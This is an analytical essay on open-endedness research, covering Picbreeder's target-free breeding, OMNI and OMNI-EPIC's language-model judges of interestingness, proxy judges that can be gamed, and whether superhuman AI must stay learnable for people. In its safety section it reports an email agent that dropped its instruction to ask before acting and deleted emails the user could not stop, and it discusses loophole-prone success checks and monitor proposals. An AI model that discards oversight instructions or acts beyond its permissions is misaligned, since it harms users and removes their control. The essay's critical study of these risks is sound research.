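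Stanley found an image resembling an alien face on the site and began breeding from it. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that the round eyes happened to move lower and started to look like wheels. Stanley kept breeding from the changed image and ended up with a picture of a sports car.

Neither of the obvious targets would have led him to the car. If he had wanted a car from the start, he would have had no reason to pick the alien face, and if he had wanted a better alien face, he would have rejected the pictures in which the eyes were sliding down.

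### Finished pictures as targets

One story can't show that a search with a target would have failed. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by using six pictures that users had already bred as targets for automated searches. The searches used the site's own evolutionary algorithm and the same kind of network, but a score replaced the user. Woolley and Stanley therefore knew that the algorithm could produce every target.

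They ran the search 20 times for each target. Each run lasted 30,000 generations, with 150 networks per generation instead of the site's 15, for a total of about 4.5 million pictures. The picture they called Skull took only 74 generations on the site, counting all its ancestors, or about 1,100 pictures.

The score compared each candidate with the target at 128 by 128 pixels. It used the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For n such features, with values c in the candidate and t in the target, the score f was

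$$\mathrm{err}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-e^{-5|c_i-t_i|}\right),\qquad f=1-\mathrm{err}^2.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted any run that scored above 0.75 as a success. They write that this threshold corresponds to an average error of 5.75%, but that figure fits the scoring formula without the square. With the square, a picture that was off by 13.8% in every feature would still pass, so the test may have been more lenient than they thought.

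| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations needed | Generations on Picbreeder | Functions and connections, new network | Functions and connections, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 19.5 and 23.4 | 6 and 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 20.3 and 26.4 | 7 and 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 18 and 24 | 10 and 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 9 and 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 25 and 75 |
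| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 23 and 57 |

Woolley and Stanley say the search failed on the more complex pictures. But Warp has a smaller network than Eye and took fewer generations on Picbreeder, so the size of the original network doesn't fully explain which targets were hard.

Even the successful runs produced inefficient networks. For the two easiest targets, the networks had about three times as many functions and four to five times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the target. The score rewards any small change that makes one part of the picture look more like the target, so the search keeps adding bits of structure to fix one part after another.

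Time may also be part of the explanation. The algorithm keeps adding structure, and Secretan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the number of generations and the number of nodes among pictures on Picbreeder. The original of Simple came from the first generation, so its network had no time to grow. The new networks also didn't grow to suit their targets. The search built far more structure than it needed for Simple, but in the ten Skull runs for which Woolley and Stanley list sizes, the final networks had only 22 to 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original that users had built.

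### What the failures mean

Users found the Skull among thousands of pictures that nobody had asked for. The experiment doesn't show that people are good at finding skulls. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, and that users who arrived with a set goal were often frustrated. This difficulty is no more a criticism of Picbreeder than it is a criticism of shuffling that you will almost certainly never deal a pack of cards in the same order again.

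Woolley and Stanley accept that the Skull appeared only once. They argue that we should judge Picbreeder by how consistently it produces interesting pictures rather than by whether it can repeat a particular one. This is reasonable, but it means the automated runs and the site had different tasks, so their success rates don't show which was better at the same task.

The failures are still informative because a search with a target, unlike a card dealer, can measure how close it has come. A route of only 74 generations to the Skull existed, but measuring closeness to the Skull didn't help the search find that route or any other.

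### Was the score to blame?

Comparing pixels is a crude way to measure resemblance. If you shift a picture of a skull slightly to one side, it still shows a skull, but many of its pixels no longer match the original. Perhaps the search would have succeeded with a better score.

Woolley and Stanley checked their score by giving the search the correct wiring for Simple, so it only had to find the strengths of five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 353 generations on average. So the score can guide a search, but they checked this only on the easiest target.

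Their main reply is that a better measure of resemblance would make the search worse. A single user bred the Eye in 12 generations, and the pictures from roughly the first seven look nothing like an eye. A perfect measure of resemblance to an eye would give those early pictures low scores. A useful score would have to measure how many steps a picture is from becoming an eye, and nobody knows how to calculate that without already knowing the steps.

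This argument is convincing for searches that keep only the candidates closest to the target. Other searches with a target can do better. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) also set pictures bred by users as targets, but kept a large collection of different kinds of candidates. A candidate could survive by being the best of its kind, even if another kind was closer to the target. This method matched the pictures far better than a plain search for the target did.

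Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can copy the Skull almost perfectly. It repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. So neither having a target nor comparing pixels is enough to make a search fail. The 2011 failures probably came from combining a target with a method that discards images that don't yet resemble it. But users had to breed the Skull before anyone could set it as a target.

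### Two networks that draw the same skull

If gradient descent can draw the Skull, it might seem not to matter how the search got there. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that it does matter, because the two networks work differently inside. They rearranged the original network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave a second network the same layers, started it with random connection strengths and trained it to draw the Skull. (Gradient descent failed when they tried it on the original wiring.)

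A node in one of these networks gives a number for each point, so you can draw any node's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final output, and many nodes show irregular patterns that look little like a skull.

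Kumar and colleagues also changed one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one connection controls how far the skull's mouth opens and another makes it wink, while in the trained network such changes distort the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and they also published the complete set. Two other Picbreeder pictures gave similar results.

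They call the Picbreeder network's organisation "unified" and "factored", because it represents each feature once and keeps separate features apart. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled". A unified, factored network is easier to build on. For example, if you want a skull with a wider mouth, it helps to have one connection that widens the mouth.

They explain the difference mainly by the order of discovery. The Skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them had a face, and had a face before any of them looked like a skull. Each new picture inherited its ancestors' structure. Gradient descent had to get both halves of the skull right at once, and nothing made it use the same parts of the network for both.

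However, the comparison changes several things at once. The Picbreeder network had no target, but it also grew from a small network, and it was produced by evolution rather than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues admit that the gradual growth probably helped. They suspect that the lack of a target matters more than the algorithm, because Woolley and Stanley's networks became bloated under the same algorithm once there was a target. If longer runs caused some of that bloat, the evidence for the target's effect is weaker.

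Two papers from 2026 suggest that a target doesn't have to produce a badly organised network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the other connection strengths and trained it on the same picture. The trained network was partly well organised and clearly tended towards symmetry, but training never recovered the organisation of the original. Users' choices had produced that wiring, so this test didn't remove their influence. But Do and colleagues also improved a densely connected network by repeatedly removing nodes that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 connections to 343. Each picture also needed a network with the right number of layers.

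In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw the Butterfly and added a second network, trained to compress the patterns inside the first. They rewarded the first network for matching the picture and for being easy to compress. Its internal patterns matched the butterfly's symmetry more closely than those of an ordinarily trained network. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2025 comparison, note that the earlier work hinted that such organisation might require an open-ended search. They now think a suitable addition to the training may be enough.

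### What the users wanted

Picbreeder had no common target, but its users still had standards for choosing pictures. Mouret (2020), in *Evolving the Behavior of Machines*, writes that they "all have some internal objective", such as resemblance to familiar objects. The labels users gave their pictures support this. The ten most common were Face, Eye, Alien, Creature, Fish, Bird, Cool Pattern, Dog, Animal and Ghost.

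Users had different tastes. Earle and colleagues describe a prolific user called BurnedDirt who concentrated on clean basic shapes and patterns of straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces. Tastes could also change during a session, as Stanley's did when the eyes began to look like wheels. The main difference from the automated runs is that Woolley and Stanley scored every candidate against the same finished picture throughout, whereas a user only had to decide which of the 15 pictures on the screen they liked at that moment.

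Some users had much more influence than others. According to Secretan and colleagues, one person published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total in 2010, and the site's builders contributed 827. The ten most productive users published over half of the top-rated pictures. The front page displayed top-rated pictures, and users continued these about four times as often as the average picture. But the page also showed random pictures, and most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents.

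The users' taste may also partly explain why the 2025 study found the Skull's network well organised. Kumar and colleagues point out that people tend to find symmetry beautiful, and that users often selected for it early. Users who had no target but liked noise might have bred networks as disorderly as the trained one.

### The four questions

The site as a whole had no end state, although some users had one in mind during a session. Secretan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^1,444,944 possible colour pictures at 500 by 400 pixels. That number is finite, so by Sigaud and colleagues' proof the site couldn't have kept producing new pictures of that size for ever. But its users came nowhere near the limit, so in practice the range of possible pictures didn't give the site an end state either.

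Picbreeder has no fixed scoring rule for choosing parents, but its designers fixed the functions, the inputs and the way networks mutate. These choices make symmetric and repeating patterns much more likely than others.

The users' judgements steered the system. When Secretan and colleagues chose parents at random for a similar number of generations, the pictures had some structure but didn't look like anything recognisable. Earle and colleagues found that the choice of judge matters too, since the pictures were less varied when AI models replaced the users.

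Each user set their own standard, and the pictures could change it. Critics are therefore right that users' judgments guided the search, but they can't say that the designers had moved a fixed objective into the users. Nobody at the start of the alien face's lineage had planned for its eyes to become wheels. Critics can still argue that the interesting part came from the users, since the same software produced nothing recognisable when the choices were random.

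## OMNI: a language model standing in for the human observer

Picbreeder depended on people to choose the parents of every new batch of pictures. People can't practically look at every task or proof when a program produces thousands of them. Hughes and colleagues suggest giving such a system a proxy observer that steers it towards what the external observer would find novel and learnable. Designers used to build these proxies from simple measures, such as how badly an agent had predicted its future reward. Hughes's team proposes foundation models instead, because they have learned something from human data about what people find interesting.

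Searching a large space seems to require a judge because nearly everything in it is dull. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long, and Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could get lost among useless proteins or obscure theorems. Restricting the search to what an agent can learn doesn't solve the problem, because a robot could go on indefinitely learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different spots.

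### How OMNI picks a task

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose what an agent should practise. The name stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". The main test was in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools.

The researchers gave the agent a pool of 1,128 tasks. They considered 15 of these interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. Another 90 were boring repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, or ten. The remaining 1,023 stood for tasks far beyond the agent's abilities, and the program simply counted every attempt at them as a failure. OMNI then chooses tasks like this:

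1. The program regularly measures how often the agent succeeds at each task, and corrects for how often random actions would succeed.
2. It compares the recent success rate with a slower-moving average. A large difference in either direction counts as learning progress, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. A rescaling gives more weight to early progress. Going from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as going from 80% to 90%.
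3. The program puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks and asks a language model which of the other tasks are boring by comparison. It then adds the most successful task that remains and asks again, until it has sorted the whole pool. If "collect wood" comes first, the model should mark "collect 2 wood" as boring, and "place table" might come next.
4. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and draws the agent's next tasks in proportion to the weights.

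If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 tasks within its reach, the 90 boring ones would take up 86% of its practice on the 105 without the language model, and 0.6% if the model sorted the tasks as the researchers did.

Zhang's team compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with using learning progress alone. They also tried BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "pick up a ball, then open a door", and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote the conditions for success in code. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned when its success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

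| Environment | Tasks in the pool | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because making tools requires collecting the same materials many times. The kitchen result is weaker evidence that judging interest helps, because the other two methods drew on random combinations of object states, most of them too difficult, while for OMNI the researchers asked GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting.

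### Who decided what was boring?

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the language model identified interesting tasks by comparing it with an "oracle", a list of such tasks they had written themselves. Agents trained with the model did almost exactly as well as agents trained with the list.

However, the researchers also put worked examples in the prompt. In one, an agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces as boring. The examples for BabyAI mark new combinations of mastered instructions as boring. So the model didn't have to infer that repeats are boring. Its agreement with the oracle shows that it could extend the researchers' standard to new cases, but not that it had learned the standard from human text.

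In another experiment, the researchers added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The language model marked these as boring, as most people would. But the agent had no prior knowledge of English, so it had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 from learning progress alone, while the oracle's agent learned 389. The model's human-like judgment was hindering training, so the researchers changed it by explaining the agent's lack of English in the prompt. The model then began to rate synonyms as interesting, and the agent learned 393 tasks.

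A language model can still judge more subtly than a formula. Zhang's team replaced the model with a fixed measure of distance between task descriptions, much as in novelty search. The measure did as well as the model when the only boring tasks were repeats, but significantly worse when they included pairs of tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", because a longer description can look new even if the agent has already mastered both parts.

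### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written in code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) dropped the fixed pool of tasks. It uses language models to invent each task and write its code, including the simulated world, the reward and the test for success. The learner is a simulated R2-D2 robot that can move, turn and jump.

Each round begins with a random task from an archive of earlier ones. A language model receives similar tasks, five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed to learn. It then proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting, and writes the code for it. A second model compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. Otherwise the robot trains on it for about an hour, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has mastered. A function in the generated code checks for success.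 If the robot fails, the system can revise the task a limited number of times before filing it as a failure.

In the run the researchers describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second model rejected only 1. Most of the steering towards interesting tasks therefore happens when the first model proposes tasks. When the researchers removed learnability from the prompt, the robot learned none of the tasks in that run.

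Faldor and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system, one without its archive and one without any request for interesting tasks. In the longer runs, they skipped training to save time and assumed that the robot would always succeed. The full system's tasks covered significantly more of a map of task descriptions than those of either reduced version. In short runs with training, the difference was not always significant.

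The comparison with human judgement tested whether the robot had succeeded at a task, not whether the task was interesting. Fifty people watched videos of the robot, and their verdicts matched the automatic check 72.7% of the time. In the run above, the robot passed the check on 16 of 22 tasks, which is also 72.7%. If the videos contained the same mix, someone who called every attempt a success would have agreed with the check just as often.

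### Newer judges

Researchers still use this design. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a recommendation program that uses a language model to compare each proposed entry with its nearest neighbours in an archive, and admits any entry the model classifies as novel.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) presents AC/DC, which evolves a collection of small language models together with the tasks that test them. A larger model writes new tasks by making old ones harder, easier or different. A judge model compares each new task with the three most similar ones and rejects it if it isn't new enough. The program also merges and slightly alters the small models, and favours models whose strengths differ from those of better ones.

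The researchers measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Eight models that AC/DC evolved from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 72-billion-parameter version by 9.78%, but the larger model had only one attempt at each question while the group had eight. When one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model answered eight times, AC/DC's lead shrank to 0.61%. Across four families of models, its average lead in this fairer comparison was 2.04%. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the novelty judge contributed or whether people would have considered the same tasks new.

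### The judge as a hidden target

The objection that the target has only moved is most convincing here. The language model and its prompt stay the same during a run, so together they are a fixed scoring rule. This rule affects what the agent learns, since OMNI's agent learned different tasks with it than without it. Its standards come from the people who wrote the model's training text, the company that trained the model and the researchers who wrote the prompt. The prompt can be very specific. OMNI-EPIC's designers ask for tasks that are useful to humans or fun to watch, and they rule out mazes.

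Defenders can reply that the judge's verdicts keep changing because it compares each artifact with a growing archive, but the rule for using that archive stays fixed. For example, *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language models, includes a prompt for scoring each new artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against all previous ones. An idea that scores 5 when it first appears should score 0 when it returns. Lehman and Stanley's defence of novelty search had the same limit.

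In OMNI-EPIC, the archive has even less influence on the second judge. The prompt allows the judge to accept a task that meets one of five criteria, and some of these, such as being fun to watch, don't involve the archive. Read literally, the prompt allows the judge to accept a near copy of an old task if it is fun to watch.

A language model might eventually do more with an archive than a distance formula can. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a growing record of discoveries could help the judge make good decisions far outside human data. They leave this for future work, and their judge is given only ten earlier tasks at a time.

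The other reply is correct that the judge doesn't name an end state. Nobody asked OMNI-EPIC for a task in which a robot lowers a drawbridge by pressing a button, and the search continued after producing it. The domain limits the search instead, since Crafter has 1,128 tasks and OMNI-EPIC's tasks must run in its physics simulator.

A critic can therefore correctly claim that a standard set by people determines what the agent practises, but not that OMNI is heading for a particular outcome. The designers can accept this because they built in human taste on purpose, to keep the search away from endless trivial variations.

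### Pleasing the proxy

A proxy for human judgment is useful only as long as it agrees with that judgment. Zhang and colleagues expect disagreement to become a problem because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In Crafter, the language model only sorts a list that the researchers wrote, so no part of the system is trained to get high ratings from it. If someone trained a task generator to get high ratings, it might find highly rated tasks that people don't care about. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the model with human feedback. The rule for judging tasks could then change, but people would still set it.

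Mistakes can occur even without such training. One task shown in OMNI-EPIC is set on a construction site, where the robot must pick up bricks, planks and scrap metal and put them in bins. The robot can't pick anything up, so the designers had told the generator to avoid such tasks. The generated code counts an object as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the object then touches a bin, which is a solid box. A robot could therefore pass by pushing everything against the outside of the bins and returning to its starting point. The mistake did no harm because the robot never trained on the task.

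OMNI-EPIC also uses a language model to measure its progress. The researchers count the tasks that the system creates, the robot learns and a language model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. This count kept rising during their runs, a result they call "a new high watermark" for the field. But the model rated every learned task as interesting, so this condition excluded nothing. That isn't surprising, since another language model had already chosen the tasks.

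Earle and colleagues compared proxies with the people they replaced. In their version of Picbreeder, vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, chose which pictures to breed. With the default settings, the models kept choosing the same pictures, and the archives contained dozens of near copies. To get more variety, the researchers gave the models up to 1,000 different personalities. With 1,000, the archives scored 0.734 for variety of meaning, about the same as the human archive's 0.730. But 10–20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were busy patterns that people couldn't interpret. The researchers suspect that these pictures fool the models, much as an optical illusion fools a person. The variety score may be unreliable for the same reason, because it relied on captions written by a vision-language model.

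A more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for the human observer. Earle's team found that Gemini 3 Pro produced worse archives than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was more likely to keep perfecting the same forms.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) notes that nobody had checked the usual proxies for mathematical interest against the results that mathematicians single out. He did so with Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Its contributors mark some theorems as main results, while others appear on curated lists or have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. A language model that saw only the theorems' statements rated singled-out theorems higher than others from the same subfield in 76% of pairs for main results, 81% for listed theorems and 77% for named ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

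A statistical formula, built on features such as the length of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on, did slightly better, at 78%, 83% and 83%. When the language model could see the proofs too, the two were about level, except that the model did better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people already teach and survey. That knowledge is less helpful to a program looking for results that nobody has taught yet. (The judge was an open model from 2024, so newer ones may do better.)

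The study also somewhat supports using one judge on behalf of many people. A single set of weights kept at least 91% of the above-chance accuracy that Gangloff got by fitting separate weights to each kind of selection. So mathematicians' ways of singling out theorems have a lot in common, at least as far as his features capture them.

Even a fairly accurate judge can fill an archive with dull things if most proposals are dull. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals would interest people, and the judge accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. It then accepts 9 interesting proposals and 99 dull ones.

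### A system that is its own observer

Hughes and colleagues also consider a superhuman AI that judges its own open-endedness. Because it could remember more than people can, it might still consider itself open-ended after people no longer did. If the AI uses its own judgments to decide what to make next, it becomes its own proxy observer.

A system's standard can then depend heavily on its own history. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) discusses one such standard. It develops Schmidhuber's idea that data are interesting while an observer is still finding better ways to compress them. The measure adds the length of the system's model to the length of the data encoded with that model. Suppose the model takes 2,000 bits and the encoded data take 8,000. A discovery leads the system to a better model that takes 2,300 bits but encodes all the data,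 including the discovery, in 7,000. The total falls from 10,000 bits to 9,300, so the discovery counts as 700 bits of progress.

Two copies of this system with different pasts could value different discoveries without being told what to prefer. But the designers still set the standard in an important sense, because they chose to reward compression and decided how the model learns. They may also have left out things people care about. By this measure, for example, a cure for a disease is worth no more than a pattern in how pebbles are arranged that saves the same number of bits.

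If the system could also rewrite the measure, the designers' influence would shrink to the initial rule and any limits they set on changing it. Critics could no longer point to a fixed target. The standard would increasingly be the system's own, so people couldn't rely on it to judge whether they would find the system's products new or be able to learn from them.

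## Superhuman AI judged by people

An AI that judged its work only by its own standard could keep finding that work new and learnable long after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues foresee this possibility, which is a problem for their title's claim that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence.

### The argument for "essential"

Hughes and colleagues don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

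1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies acquire new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A system that outdoes people so broadly must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
4. Training ever larger models on data collected in advance is unlikely to produce this ability.
5. Developers who want superhuman AI therefore have to add it, for instance by having a foundation model propose ideas, test them against evidence and build on the results.

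Step 3 follows only if invention is among the tasks. An AI that diagnosed diseases, translated novels and flew planes better than anyone might satisfy the first premise without inventing anything. If the tasks include scientific research, the step is reasonable, since doing better than every scientist means finding things that no scientist has found. Even then, the step supports only the version of the definition with a time horizon. Human scientists have made finitely many discoveries so far, so an AI could surpass them without continuing to make discoveries forever.

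The first two premises also concern only what the AI can produce. The 2024 definition further requires that an observer can learn from the products, and steps 1 to 3 do not guarantee that people could.

### The forecast about passive data

Step 4 rests on a 2024 forecast by Hughes and colleagues that models trained on passive data would soon stop improving through scaling alone. Passive data are previously collected texts, pictures and other records, and scaling means using more data, bigger models and more computing power. They cited a study suggesting that high-quality data might soon run out, and argued that such data rarely record how people arrive at new ideas.

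They concede that a suitable dataset is possible in principle, because any superhuman AI will have used some total amount of data by the time it exists. But they doubt that anyone could collect that data efficiently in advance, since the data the system needs next depends on what it has already produced and what its observers now believe.

AI as a whole has not levelled off. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, write that language models improved so much within a few months that they can now solve major open problems in many fields. This doesn't refute the forecast, because developers no longer rely on passive data alone. Models also learn by attempting problems and adjusting to feedback on their answers. *Beyond Fixed Representations* points out that AI has made discoveries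 fastest in fields such as code and mathematics, where a program can easily check results and developers can reinforce whatever works.

The forecast is still untested, because developers could have changed methods either because passive data was yielding less and less or because practice with a checker was simply a more efficient way to improve.

Hughes and colleagues can still claim some credit, because they recommended reinforcement learning as one of four routes to open-endedness. But these fields have fixed scoring rules, such as whether a program passes its tests or a checker accepts a proof. The successes are therefore better evidence for learning from experience than for searching without a fixed goal.

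### When people can no longer follow

People can't do what a superhuman AI does, but they may still be able to learn from it, just as you may be able to follow a proof you couldn't find yourself. If the AI's results became so complicated that seeing one no longer helped anybody predict the next, it would still be superhuman, since nobody could match it, but it would no longer be learnable for any human observer. It would then lack the open-endedness that is supposed to be essential to superhuman AI. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system "would no longer be open-ended for human observers", much as AlphaZero stops being open-ended for an average player.

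Producing artifacts too quickly could have the same effect, even if people could understand every one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October. A team that spent a week on each would need about seven years to study them all. The learnability condition requires every artifact to improve an observer's predictions, which a result can't do until the observer reads it.

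One solution is to limit the claim to AI that can teach people. The claim is then defensible but nearly trivial, because it means little more than that an AI that keeps teaching people new things must keep producing new things they can learn.

Another option is to make the AI its own observer. Human limits then don't matter, but it is unclear why a superhuman AI would have to surprise itself. A perfect Go player is superhuman at Go, and it is never surprised by the results of any policy. An AI with equally complete knowledge of many tasks may be impossible to build, but the definition of superhuman intelligence doesn't exclude it.

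The third option is to treat open-endedness for people as a requirement on what developers should build. On this reading, open-endedness is essential to a superhuman AI in the way brakes are essential to a car. We require brakes because a car can be built without them.

Hughes and colleagues lean towards this reading when they discuss safety. They write that any open-ended system we want to build should "bring human observers along with it", because people who don't understand a system's products can't give it informed guidance. They also hold that, for safety, humans must take priority over the AI itself as observers. Yet in their conclusion they present open-endedness for a human observer as a requirement for progress towards superhuman AI. The safety argument doesn't support that, because a system can be superhuman without being safe.

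The requirement also changes the answer to the objection about hidden goals. Hughes and colleagues suggest, for example, building systems whose goal is to teach their human observers. The designers of such a system would deliberately build a human standard into it. What people can learn would influence what the system produces, so the human observer would no longer be external.

### Novelty as a safety problem

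While Hughes and colleagues see danger in losing learnability, Sheth and colleagues see it in the other condition, novelty. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025, revised 2026), they argue that an open-ended system is unpredictable by definition, because it will always go on to produce something harder to predict, whatever its overseers have learned so far. A safety check that the system passes today may therefore not cover what it produces later.

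They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(A)\mid M_t\big],$$

where h is the harm that A does and M_t is the observer's model after t artifacts. A safety check fails, in their sense, if one artifact falls below an acceptable level of risk and a later one exceeds it. But their formula uses the same M_t for both artifacts, so the observer already expects the later one to be too risky. It would be worse if the observer's estimate were low and wrong, as it might be for one of their own examples, a discovery that makes dangerous biological agents possible.

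An artifact can be hard to predict without being harmful. The positions of a random walk, for example, become harder to predict over time but are harmless. So novelty makes harm harder to rule out, but doesn't by itself make it more likely.

The revised paper describes an AI agent working in a user's email inbox. To save memory, it discarded an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This was a serious failure of control, but it is weak evidence about open-endedness. Deleting emails takes little invention, and, as Sheth and colleagues say, the agent was still pursuing its task.

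Sheth and colleagues' social argument is more convincing. Open-ended AI could produce new things faster than society can interpret and govern them, and people can't inspect everything. They propose lightweight automatic monitors that pass suspicious cases on to more capable ones. They also propose limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, which would protect learnability but reduce novelty. They claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third, but they don't prove this. A system that explained its results well might be safer at the same speed.

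They also warn that people's values could shift to fit what machines produce. People might then approve of a system's products only because the system had shaped their standards.

### A counterexample that people digested

The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is a good test of whether people can learn from results they couldn't reach themselves. One example concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture said that if you can undo such a map near every point, you can undo it everywhere. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to find a map that refutes the conjecture in three dimensions:

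$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)\end{aligned}$$

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't determine the input from the output. You can still undo the map near every point, because its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around a point, only needs to be nonzero and is −2 everywhere.

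Checking this is quick, but finding it looks extremely unlikely. The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel, and three polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients in total.

Tao explains much of the miracle in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted the day after the announcement. He starts with multiplying polynomials. You can split (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, so you can't tell from the product alone which pair was multiplied. But if you know roughly what the pair was, you can recover it, because a small change in the product moves each root only slightly. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as long as the two share no root and you fix how they divide any constant factor.

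A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients in total. Tao imposes two equations on them, which leaves three dimensions, and shows by calculation that the result is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. He admits he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this last step.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation. They explain which terms appear in the map but call its coefficients an open problem, although Tao's construction leads to the same map after trivial changes of variable. So people have learned from this counterexample, but they had to work out most of the explanation themselves. Tao did use a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations.

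### Proofs that some experts understand

In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial's variables are all 0 or 1, and its value stays between 0 and 1 but varies by a reasonable amount, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer could imitate a quantum one on most random inputs by looking up the most influential variable, then the next, until the answer hardly depended on the rest.

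PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the company's research system had found a proof, using an unreleased Anthropic model. Two days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood it and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He trusted the proof because the proof-checking program Lean had accepted it and because other experts had followed it, four of whom had already written an exposition. The proof rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected to exist, but another computer scientist had told 137,000 followers on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

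Dana Moshkovitz had a harder time with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how difficult it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. She had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that Aaronson published, she called the paper impossible to read without AI help and its main construction "alien". When she asked the AI model Astra what one part of the proof established, it combined claims from all over the paper in its answer. Still, she expected to learn a lot from the paper.

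AI has also surprised experts. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as a power of n, and many researchers were extremely confident that the lowest possible power was 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson, who had doubted that it was 2 but never expected such a proof so soon, reported this in a post called *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

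So at least some people can learn from these results. It is less clear whether the results meet the definition's learnability condition. For that, understanding one proof would have to make the next one easier to predict, which nobody in these accounts tested.

### Truth and understanding

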